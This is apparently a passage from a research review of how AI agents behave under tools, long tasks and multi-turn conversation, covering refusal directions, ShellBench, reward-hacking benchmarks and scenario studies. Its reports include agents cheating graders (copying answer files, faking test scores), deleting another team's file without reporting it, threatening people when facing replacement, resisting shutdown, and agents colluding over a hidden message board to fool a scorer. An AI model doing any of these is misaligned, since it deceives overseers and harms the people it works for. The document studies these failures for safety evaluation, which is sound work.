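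Describing the model as an agent made little consistent difference. Showing it the tools lowered refusals in all eight models, even though the user still asked for prose. This step accounted for 35% to 88% of the total drop in refusals, or 23% to 62% when the researchers removed a line in the system prompt that told the model to issue tool calls. By the last step, refusal rates had dropped by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B both refused about 94% of the tasks in chat, but when told to act, Llama refused 10% and Gemma 78%.

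The tasks ask for actions that a model in chat cannot perform, so a reply such as "I have no access to that database" looks like a refusal even though the model might act if it had access. Rodríguez and colleagues did not count replies that gave only this reason, which made up at most about 5% of chat replies to harmful tasks. The two Llama models usually refused without giving a reason, so their chat refusal rates could still be too high.

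The researchers also ran the tasks over many turns. Refusal rates differed from those in a single exchange by an average of 6 percentage points, in no consistent direction. For most of these models, a short test with tools predicted refusals in longer runs fairly well. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, refusing 8% of tasks in one exchange and 32% over many turns.

### Models that rarely call tools look safe

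The main confound in comparing safe-call rates is that a model can score as safe simply by not calling any tools. In GAP, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no tool call in 74% of harmful-request runs under the neutral prompt, compared with 7% for DeepSeek V3.2. When runs without a tool call are excluded, the range of safe-call rates across the six models falls from 21–80% to 11–24%.

| Model | No calls, neutral | No calls, safety | Safe if any call, neutral | Safe if any call, safety |
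|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 93% | 24% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22% | 67% | 11% | 15% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 21% | 49% | 15% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 23% | 14% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19% | 58% | 14% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 14% | 53% | 11% | 15% |

The safety instructions seem to have worked mostly by stopping the models from using tools at all. When a model did make a call, the instructions barely changed its chance of avoiding a forbidden one. A drop in tool use also explains most of DeepSeek's odd result under the prompt that encouraged tool use, where its safe-call rate rose from 21% to 50%. For unknown reasons, that prompt made DeepSeek use tools less, and the share of its runs without a call rose from 7% to 35%.

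However, the adjusted figures are too harsh as a measure of judgement. In most of GAP's domains, any call to a tool that returns sensitive data counts as forbidden. A model that understood such a request and refused it properly would make no call, so the adjustment would discard that run. The adjusted rates describe how models behave after they start using tools, which is only part of what an operator wants to know.

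Benign requests can help show whether a model is refusing harmful tasks or just rarely uses tools. Command R 7B called a tool on only 11% of Gupta and colleagues' harmful requests, and every one of those runs was unsafe. It called a tool on just 40% of the benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B, so part of its low rate of unsafe calls came from a general tendency not to use tools. The seven models that Nawal and colleagues tested fetched the web page for 95% to 100% of benign requests to summarise it, but for only 8% to 90% of harmful requests, so they were clearly responding, at least in part, to what was requested.

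A model can also give a harmful answer without using the tool. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 8% of the harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models. When it did not fetch the page, it often gave a harmful answer from memory. Overall, 67% of its responses were harmful, the third-highest rate. Counting only tool calls would have made it look like the safest model.

### How tool descriptions weaken refusals

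Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that text and tool calls come from partly separate processes inside a model, and that safety training has mainly shaped the text. Their experiment recorded only outputs, so it could not test this. Other researchers have studied the internal workings of open models.

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Suppose researchers record the activations at the end of many harmful prompts and many benign ones, and average each group. The difference between the averages is a direction in the space of possible activations:

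$$r=\mu_{\mathrm{harmful}}-\mu_{\mathrm{benign}},\qquad s(h)=\frac{h\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

Here *h* is the list of activations for a new prompt, and *s*(*h*) measures how far *h* lies along the direction. Researchers found earlier that adding this direction to a chat model's activations could make the model refuse harmless requests, and that removing it could make the model accept harmful ones. They therefore call it the refusal direction.

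In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated why Llama 3.1-8B refused 58% of a set of harmful requests in chat format but only 3% of the same requests in agent format. The agent format added a description of the model's role, instructions for using tools, and descriptions of the tools.

The researchers added these parts one at a time and measured how well the refusal direction from chat still separated harmful from benign requests. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random benign one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

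| Prompt | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Plus role description | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Plus instructions for using tools | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Plus tool descriptions | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Long chat, no tools | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Agent prompt, tools described in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Agent prompt, tools described with nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

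The tool descriptions caused about three quarters of the average fall. Pan and colleagues added the parts in a fixed order, so another order might divide the fall differently. The longer prompt cannot explain most of the fall, because scores fell only slightly when the researchers padded the chat prompt with harmless role descriptions to about the length of the agent prompt.

The format of the tool descriptions mattered more than their meaning. Developers normally write them in a schema, a structured format with brackets, field names and data types. Pan and colleagues rewrote the schemas as short plain-text descriptions that kept each tool's name, purpose and inputs, and much of the separation returned. When they kept the schema but replaced its meaningful words with invented ones, the scores stayed low. This may be because models see schemas in training mostly when learning to call tools,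 so the format itself may prompt them to act.

The researchers tested whether this change in activations affects behaviour by subtracting the average shift caused by the schema format while Llama 3.1-8B was answering. At a moderate strength, refusals rose from 5% to 47.5%, and harmful tool calls fell from 95% to 45%. At twice that strength, 77.5% of the outputs were unusable. The experiment is evidence that the format makes the model less likely to refuse, but it covered only one small, older model.

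The proposed remedy has two steps. The model first reads the request with plain-text descriptions of the tools and decides whether it would be unsafe to carry out. If it judges the request safe, the normal agent runs with the original tool schemas. On harmful tasks from AgentHarm, this raised the average refusal rate of four models from 23.8% to 70.6%. A safety check that kept the schemas raised it to 45.0%, so the extra check accounts for a little under half of the gain.

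The advantage of plain text came mainly from the small models. With the safety check in place, switching to plain text raised refusals from 6.2% to 72.2% in Llama 3.1-8B and from 36.9% to 73.3% in Qwen3-8B. Refusals rose by only 9 points in Gemini 3.1 Flash and fell from 66.4% to 57.4% in GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini did handle more tasks correctly with plain text when benign tasks are included, but the drop in refusals is a reason to doubt that schemas do the same damage in stronger models.

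### Why the refusal signal is only part of the explanation

If a weaker refusal signal fully explained the unsafe tool calls, restoring the signal should stop them. Gupta and colleagues tried this with activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations in one run with values from another. In runs with tools, they set the strength of the refusal signal at one layer to its value in the matching chat run, leaving the prompt unchanged.

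Restoring the signal with the patch stopped 13% of unsafe calls in Llama-3.1-70B, 20% in Mistral-7B, 24% in Qwen3-14B, 34% in Command R 7B and 90% in Gemma-3-27B, though Gemma and Command R had made few unsafe calls before the patch. When the patch worked, the model usually made no call rather than a safer one. Of the calls that patched models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe.

The signal still helped predict unsafe calls. It was weaker with tools in four of the five models, and in all five, unsafe calls were more likely when it was weaker. The low patching figures may understate its role, because the researchers may not have found the right direction in every model. Removing a true refusal direction should make a model refuse less in chat, but removing the one they found made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. Refusal may also depend on several directions or layers, in which case patching only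 one would not restore it.

Rodríguez and colleagues suggest instead that the model still recognises harm but needs a stronger signal before it refuses. Directions learned in chat still separated harmful from benign requests in tool prompts, with AUROC scores of 0.758 to 0.913. The researchers then compared requests with similar harm scores in the two settings. The models refused even low-scoring requests in chat, but when they had tools they mostly complied until the score was much higher. Among the third of requests with the lowest scores, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat.

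The two accounts are similar. Both groups found that the chat direction's AUROC for Llama 3.1-8B fell in the full agent prompt, from 0.927 to 0.740 for Pan and colleagues and from 0.947 to 0.809 for Rodríguez and colleagues. Pan and colleagues emphasise the loss, while Rodríguez and colleagues emphasise how much information remains. Both built their main direction by comparing harmful with benign requests, although one group calls it a refusal direction and the other a harm direction. This direction may track whether the model recognises harm more closely than whether it decides to refuse. Tools could weaken that recognition somewhat and also raise the threshold for refusing.

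Nawal and colleagues tested more directly whether refusing in text and withholding a tool call are linked. Strengthening the text-refusal signal changed the rate of tool calls in four of their seven models, with effects ranging from a 71-point drop to a 12-point rise. They also trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 benign examples, none of which involved tools. In three models, calls on harmful requests fell by 20, 55 and 62 points, and the models still used the tool for at least 95% of benign requests. The other four called the tool less often on benign requests or produced faulty output. This was a pilot with one training run per model, but it suggests that refusing in text and withholding a call are not fully separate in at least some models.

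### Smaller effects in newer models

In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that accept both images and text. These include the newest proprietary models in this group of experiments, among them Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, both from spring 2026. Each harmful request came with an image, and the tools could zoom in, label objects, read text or run code on the image. The harm tested was a dangerous written answer rather than a forbidden tool call, so the results show whether using ordinary tools weakens refusals in text.

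The failure rate, the share of harmful requests that a model did not refuse, rose in all 11 models, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. It went from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4, from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 38.7% to 51.3% for GLM-5V-Turbo. These changes are far smaller than the largest falls in the small open models, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the gap to better models. The effect also appeared outside the researchers' own scaffold. In a separate test of Gemini 3 Flash, the failure rate was 48.2% with Google's built-in system for using image tools, compared with 33.1% for the ordinary version.

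Takehi and colleagues suggest that tool results push the original request further back in the context, so its harmful purpose has less influence on the answer. They call this context dilution. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures were close to zero when it made no tool calls and became more common with each additional call. But a model doesn't need to keep calling tools once it is going to refuse, so the refusal could be causing the low number of calls.

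The tools' output seemed to matter little. The failure rate was 34.2% with a fake zoom tool that returned the original image and 34.0% with a working one. In another experiment, the researchers repeated the request and image just before the final answer, which lowered the failure rate by 7.6% on average. This is better evidence for context dilution because the researchers controlled the change, although repeating a request may also give the model a second chance to consider it.

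## What do long tasks reveal about a model's conduct?

An agent can do harm that nobody asked for. It may delete a file that a colleague needs, send private records to the wrong place, or fake a result to pass a check. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday tasks and found that 11% of the runs in which an agent did the work correctly still failed a safety requirement. A long task gives a model many more chances to go wrong in these ways than a single prompt does. The measured rates vary widely between models and depend on how much temptation the evaluators build into the test.

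### How small risks add up

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of breaking a rule at each step, and each step is independent of the others. Its chance of breaking at least one rule in *n* steps is

$$1-(1-p)^n,\qquad 1-0.99^{200}\approx 87\%$$

If a model has a 1% risk of committing a violation at each step, the chance of at least one violation over 10 steps is about 10%. An evaluator who tested this model with 100 single prompts, each carrying the same risk, would have a 37% chance of seeing no violations.

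Real steps are not independent. An exact formula replaces the fixed *p* with *h*ₜ, the chance of a violation at step *t* if there has been none so far:

$$\Pr(\text{at least one violation})=1-\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-h_t)$$

The true figure can be well below 87% if violations cluster in a few runs. If nine tasks in ten carried no risk and the tenth carried a 10% risk at every step, the average risk per step would still be 1%, but only about 10% of 200-step runs would contain a violation. Task success clusters in a similar way. In ShellBench, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the model would pass all three attempts on 24% of tasks and at least one on 95%. It actually passed all three on 49% and at least one on 75%, most likely because some tasks were much easier for it than others.

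The true figure can also be higher than 87%. Later steps may be harder, or an earlier mistake may leave the agent with no honest way to finish on time. A rate measured on single prompts or early steps would then be too low. One violation can lead to another, as when an agent edits a log to hide that it deleted a file. This raises the number of violations in a run but not the chance of having at least one.

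*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models took illegitimate shortcuts in chains of one to seven linked tasks, such as cleaning data, training a model on it and testing the result. The rate was low for chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. If every task had carried the same independent risk, the rate would have risen smoothly. Thaman points out that the fifth task was the first one graded on criteria hidden from the agent, so the agent could no longer check its own work. The evidence for the jump is thin, because each model attempted only five chains of each length, and the average rate of 8.1% at length five represents about five chains out of 65.

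### Correct work that fails a safety check

ShellBench tests agents on everyday tasks (Koc, 2026, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*). A typical task consists of a request of about 43 words and a workspace of about 188 files, including emails, receipts, calendars and saved web pages. Most tasks include a complication, such as an outdated record, two similar accounts or, in some cases, a malicious instruction hidden in a file. Each task has correctness requirements, and most also have safety requirements. In one task, the agent must prepare an archive to send outside an organisation, leaving out passwords and private staff details. About 15% of attempts failed that safety check.

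Koc and colleagues ran 19 models in five scaffolds on 100 tasks, a total of 84,600 attempts. The agent met every correctness requirement in 40,871 attempts, but 4,560 of these (11.2%) failed a safety requirement. An earlier version of the results, with 12 models and 53,100 attempts, gave a similar rate of 9.9% (2,589 of 26,151). Agents that got the work wrong failed a safety requirement about twice as often, in 23% of attempts, so correct work was associated with safer conduct but did not ensure it.

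| Model | Attempts passed | Attempts failing a safety check | Correct attempts failing a safety check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 9.4% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 12.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 9.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 20.6% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 16.2% | 14.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 19.9% | 26.1% | 23.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 20.6% | 7.9% |

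GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon passed almost the same share of attempts, but Gemini's correct work failed a safety check more than three times as often. Someone choosing between them by pass rate alone would miss this. Safety failure rates varied much less between scaffolds, averaging from 16.1% to 18.1%.

Koc and colleagues acknowledge that these failures do not measure harm. In a freight task, 40% of attempts recommended a duplicate payment, a wrong invoice total or charges from the wrong month, which are costly but ordinary mistakes. Among the published tasks, the safety check that agents failed most often required them to make sure that someone could collect a child from school. Agents failed it in 76% of attempts, and an answer could fail just by not mentioning the pickup. The researchers judged that an answer could fail five of the ten most-failed checks in these tasks by not mentioning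 the relevant issue, so the safety score partly measures how complete an answer is.

Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. When people rechecked a sample of its safety verdicts, they agreed with 81 of its 84 passes and 10 of its 17 fails. The sample is too small to show whether the true failure rate is higher or lower than the reported one. Wrong fails inflate the reported rate, but about 94% of individual safety verdicts were passes, so even a few wrong passes per hundred could cancel out the wrong fails.

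ShellBench also has no single-prompt version of its tasks, so it cannot show whether the same models would have been safer giving one answer. Its runs are fairly short, with a median of one to three minutes depending on the scaffold.

Other tests have found similar problems. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) gave three agents 12 realistic tasks involving sensitive data, with no attacker, and none was both correct and safe in every task. In *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), the best of 13 agents completed 35% of the tasks without a safety violation. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) found that much of the unsafe behaviour across seven models came from harmless-looking requests that had an easy but unsafe solution.

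### Cheating on the grader

An agent reward hacks when it exploits the way its work is scored to get credit. In one of Thaman's tasks, the agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 instead found the grader's answer file and copied the answers in two calls. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and test a small machine-learning model. It read the program that checked submissions, found that the program never opened the trained model, and submitted invented test scores with an empty file in place of the model.

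A grader that looked only at the final answer could have accepted both. Thaman caught them by logging every file that the agents read or changed and by recomputing the results. *EvilGenie* (Gabor et al., 2025) compared ways of detecting such cheating in programming tasks where agents could write the expected test answers into their code or edit the tests. A model acting as judge was highly effective in clear cases, and extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly. The agents' reasoning can also reveal cheating. In models with visible reasoning, 72% of the cheating episodes that Thaman recorded included an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was more efficient.

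Thaman made a harder version of each task, with more data, tighter limits and additional hidden checks, but the same opportunities to cheat. All 13 models cheated more often on the harder versions. The rate for o3, for example, rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which never cheated on the standard tasks, cheated on 1.8% and 1.2% of the harder ones. Those two increases are too small to be reliable individually, but the rise across all 13 models suggests that a model that doesn't cheat on easier tasks may still cheat on harder ones.

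The test environment also affected how often models cheated. When Thaman hid the grader's files and added stricter checks, the average cheating rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% and 82.8%). A low cheating rate can therefore mean that a model is honest or that it had few chances to cheat.

The newest of those 13 models date from late 2025. For current models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often each of 20 cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's rates with those from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

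| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal gives an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so small differences in the table mean little. But the gap between the top and bottom is far too wide to be due to chance.

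Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers some harmful side effects. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting what it had done. The agent met the stated goal, so the run would have passed a check of free space alone.

Even the lowest rate can matter over many runs. If a model cheats in 0.8% of runs and the runs are independent, there is a 55% chance that it will cheat at least once in 100 runs. The rate in practice could be higher or lower, since an operator's tasks may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's. A model with a low cheating rate can also still be careless. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of the Gray Swan runs but failed a safety check in 14.2% of its correct ShellBench attempts.

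Explicit rules do not always prevent cheating when an agent is under pressure. *cs2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure* describes experiments in which four models attempted a simple sorting task under 24 conditions, which varied the threats, the difficulty and whether the prompt prohibited cheating. When the task was impossible, the agents often cheated to pass the tests, sometimes even when the prompt explicitly told them not to. They often acknowledged that they were being dishonest.

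### Moral judgement and conduct

Researchers can test a model's conduct by asking it whether an action is ethical or by putting it in a situation where the action would help it reach a goal. Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic made the second kind of test well known in 2025 with a simulated company in which agents read office email and faced threats such as replacement. Some models threatened people when their continued operation seemed at risk. The study used only a few hand-written scenarios.

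Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, used language models to generate thousands of scenarios. Each gives the agent a role, a problem, a set of tools, and facts that might lead it to do something harmful. Nobody in the scenario asks the agent to cause harm, and it always has at least one safe solution. In one example, an agent summarises patient records for an overwhelmed hospital. Another ambulance is on the way, and a nurse says that the next summary is still processing. The agent has one tool that summarises records and another that uploads files to an outside service. The risky action is to send the patients' records to that service to speed up the work.

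The researchers tested GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in three ways. When they described a risky action and asked whether it was ethical, the model approved of it in 3.25% of cases. When they asked it to choose between the risky action and a safe one, it chose the risky one 13.5% of the time. As an agent with tools, it took the risky action in 20% of scenarios. Testing only its moral judgement would have understated how often it took risky actions as an agent.

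This supports the doubt raised by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young about using a model's answers to predict what an agent will do. But it doesn't isolate the effect of being able to act. The questions briefly outlined each scenario, while the agent received detailed logs and messages and could make up to ten tool calls. The two-option question also gave the model a safe solution, whereas the agent had to find one. The published percentages don't show how often GPT-4.1 took an action that it had called unethical.

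The 21 models took risky actions at an average rate of 20.9%, ranging from 10.7% for Claude 4.5 to 25.6% for the small model Qwen3 1.7B. The most common harms were mundane. Agents disclosed sensitive data in 41.5% of the scenarios designed to test for it and deceived someone in 37.0%, but they committed blackmail in only 0.3%. They were more likely to misbehave to save effort (26.0%) than to resist shutdown (15.8%).

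Instructing GPT-4.1 to avoid legally or ethically questionable behaviour lowered its rate of risky actions only slightly, from 20% to 17% of scenarios. The instruction prevented risky actions in about 8% of scenarios, but new ones appeared in another 5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the instruction itself changed the agent's decisions in unintended ways. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain some of the new failures.

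### Do contrived scenarios exaggerate the risk?

Evaluators can raise the rate of misconduct by making a scenario more tempting or by removing the alternatives. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports misconduct rates above 65% for most of the ten models tested, and above 98% for Gemini 3 Flash. In its scenarios, an agent's goal of being useful or continuing to run conflicted with a safety rule. One model rewrote each plot until another judged the conflict strong enough. The agent then chose from a fixed list of actions, half of them harmful, and only two actions could end the scenario early, one safe and one harmful. An agent that picked at random would be as likely to end on the harmful action as on the safe one. These rates are therefore poor estimates of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

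Defenders of these tests can reply that a harmful choice is still informative when a safe one was available. Wang and colleagues always offered safe actions, which a well-behaved agent would have chosen however dramatic the plot. Extreme scenarios can also expose rare behaviour that would take a very large number of ordinary runs to find. This makes them useful for discovering what a model might do, but it doesn't make the rates they produce better forecasts.

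Agents also misbehave in milder tests, though less often and less dramatically. Koc and colleagues based their tasks on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants, and agents failed safety checks in 17% of attempts. The contrast between the 2025 blackmail results and the 0.3% rate found by Chen and colleagues suggests that the objection is strongest for the most alarming behaviour, although the two studies tested different models. Agents leak data and take shortcuts in far more ordinary settings.

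A related worry is that models misbehave in these tests because they treat the scenarios as fiction. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 took risky actions 21.25% of the time when told that its actions had real consequences and 18.75% of the time when told that the scenario was simulated. With 400 scenarios, that difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the model behaved better when told that the consequences were real. However, neither statement may have changed whether the model treated the scenario as real.

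### When agents can share what they learn

Most of these experiments test one agent at a time, but a real case from July 2026 shows how conduct can change when agents communicate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. They found a way to exchange messages on a shared board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Together they looked for a general way to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

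METR found that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone. Some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the others. A lone agent would have had no reason to do this, so testing agents alone could not have revealed it.

This incident shows another way the independence assumption can fail. When agents can communicate, a trick that one of them discovers becomes available to all the others, so a cheating rate measured on isolated agents could be far too low for the group. The incident was not a controlled experiment, however, and it cannot show how many of the agents would have tried to cheat without the message board.

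## How does behaviour change over a conversation?

Language models often do worse at a task when the user explains it over several messages than when the user gives every detail at once. In a 2025 experiment with 15 models, splitting up the instructions cut scores by an average of 39%. Newer models' scores seem to drop less when details arrive late, but these models still struggle when the user switches tasks. Models can also become more likely to agree with a user's mistakes as a conversation goes on. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long chats.

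Chat software normally sends the model the whole conversation at each turn, including the model's own earlier replies. If the model guessed a missing detail in its first reply, the guess is still in the context at the fifth turn, and the model may build on it as if the user had supplied it. A single-prompt test can't detect this kind of error, because the model has no earlier replies to build on.

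### Giving an instruction in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took tasks from existing benchmarks and split each instruction into pieces, which they call shards. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he will take to have 60. The first shard contains only the question of how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Other shards give how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants and how fast they melt. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn, choosing whichever best suited the conversation.

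Suppose a user asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and eight melt each hour. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. If the user mentions the melting only in the last message, the model may already have answered three hours, and it then has to abandon that answer.

The researchers compared these conversations with two single-prompt versions, one with the original instruction and one with all the shards in a list. Models' scores on the list were 95.1% of their scores on the original, so the rewording explains little of the 39% drop. The scoring also favoured the conversations, since a model got credit for its best answer at any turn but had only one attempt at a single prompt. The experiment covered six kinds of task, including code, database queries and document summaries, and more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

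Laban and colleagues ran each test ten times to separate two kinds of loss. If *S* is the set of ten scores and P₉₀ and P₁₀ are its 90th and 10th percentiles, then aptitude *A* and unreliability *U* are

$$A=P_{90}(S),\qquad U=P_{90}(S)-P_{10}(S)$$

Moving from the original prompt to a conversation lowered aptitude by an average of 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 90th-percentile score fell from 83 to 71, while its 10th-percentile score fell from 70 to 20. The researchers concluded that conversation mainly makes models less reliable.

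These measures probably exaggerate the contrast. Four of the six tasks score an answer as either right or wrong, so a model that solves a problem in only two of ten runs still gets an aptitude of 100 on it. If a model fell from ten correct runs to two, its aptitude would stay the same and the whole loss would count as unreliability.

The researchers identified several likely causes. Models proposed full answers too early, filled gaps with assumptions, and kept patching those answers. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did about as badly as the others, perhaps because their longer replies contained more assumptions. Repeating the earlier shards at every turn improved scores by 15–20%, but warning the model that details might arrive gradually added only about 1%. Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new chat and put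 everything into one message.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the models have the necessary ability but misunderstand what users mean. The same models usually solved the tasks when they got every detail at once in a list, which supports this view. The paper proposes using a second model to turn the user's messages into explicit instructions. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, instead reduced the drop in performance by training models to keep a short running summary of the conversation. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training on a model's own single-turn answers can largely close the gap caused by incomplete requests.

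### Results with newer models

Laban's team repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested what happens when users also change their minds. The simulated user might reveal a detail late, revise one, or switch to a related task. Each conversation ends with the original benchmark task, so the researchers could use its answer key. The table gives GPT-5.5's scores.

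| What the user does | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Software fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everything at once | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| Reveals details late, twice | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| Revises details, twice | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Switches task, twice | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| All six changes | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

When details came late, GPT-5.5's score fell by only 3 points on maths but by 19 on web search. In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4.1 had fallen from 91.7% to 70.7% on problems from the same maths benchmark, although many of those conversations had more pieces. Switching tasks lowered scores most on maths and database queries. The software column covers only 50 tasks, so each task is worth two points and the small differences there mean little.

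Part of the loss came from the model misreading the user's current request. Restating that request in full at every turn raised GPT-5.5's score on database queries after task switches from 65% to 75%. That was still below the 80% it scored with a single prompt, so the old material in the context may have lowered its accuracy even when the request was clear.

GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 scored between 56% and 84% on the software tasks with a single prompt, but all three scored 0% after six changes. Tack and colleagues found that several agents, including GPT-5.1, used up their 100 tool calls per turn or ran out of time, so the zeros don't show that the models had lost track of the request. DeepSeek V3.2, which had 200 calls per turn, scored 76% in both settings.

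One model's lead over another on single prompts can also disappear in conversation. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B scored 5.1 points above a Gemma model when each question came in one prompt, but the two scored about the same when the details of each question were spread over several turns.

### Follow-up requests and tools

People also ask for more once they have an answer. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) introduces 2,620 problems in which a simulated user makes a vague request and then two follow-ups. In one, the user asks when a "big game" is, and the agent has to find out that the user means a Los Angeles Lakers basketball game in October. It can then choose among 48 functions for looking up sports data, searching the web and finding places.

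The best of nine agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 69.6% of individual requests but completed all three requests in only 39.8% of dialogues. Most of this gap comes from requiring three successes, since three independent requests at that rate would all succeed in only about 34% of dialogues. The actual figure is higher because successes cluster, as in ShellBench, perhaps partly because a good start helps with later requests. The stricter measure makes the benchmark look harder, but it ranks the nine models almost identically.

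Scores for each position in the conversation are more informative about its effect. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 74.7% of initial requests, 65.4% of first follow-ups and 68.6% of second follow-ups. All nine models did best on the initial request. But the follow-ups were different requests, and the model that judged success could not see tool results from earlier in the dialogue, so it may have marked agents down for correctly reusing information. Gholami and colleagues therefore say that the decline cannot be attributed solely to the follow-ups' dependence on earlier turns.

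*ToolTurns* also scored the quality of each dialogue, including its consistency and efficiency. GPT-5.4-mini came first on this measure but second to last on task success. It made few tool calls and wrote coherent replies, but often failed to give users what they asked for.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) found a similar decline with follow-up questions from real patients. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 by the second follow-up. GPT-4o's fell less, from 58.2 to 50.2, so GPT-5's lead roughly halved. Here too, scores may have fallen because the later questions were harder.

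### People using medical chatbots

The experiments so far mostly used simulated users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the UK to assess medical scenarios as if they were at home. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any other source. Most of the control group used a search engine or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

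When the models received the full scenarios, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

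Some of the loss occurred before the model gave its advice. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read, the participant's opening message left out important information. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

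Participants also had trouble using the models' advice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were relevant, and participants often failed to pick the right ones. In a single-prompt test of medical knowledge, the evaluator supplies the facts and scores the model's answer directly, so neither problem appears. For some conditions, the models scored above 80% on exam questions, while fewer than 20% of participants using the models identified the condition correctly. Tests with simulated patients did not predict the human results well either.

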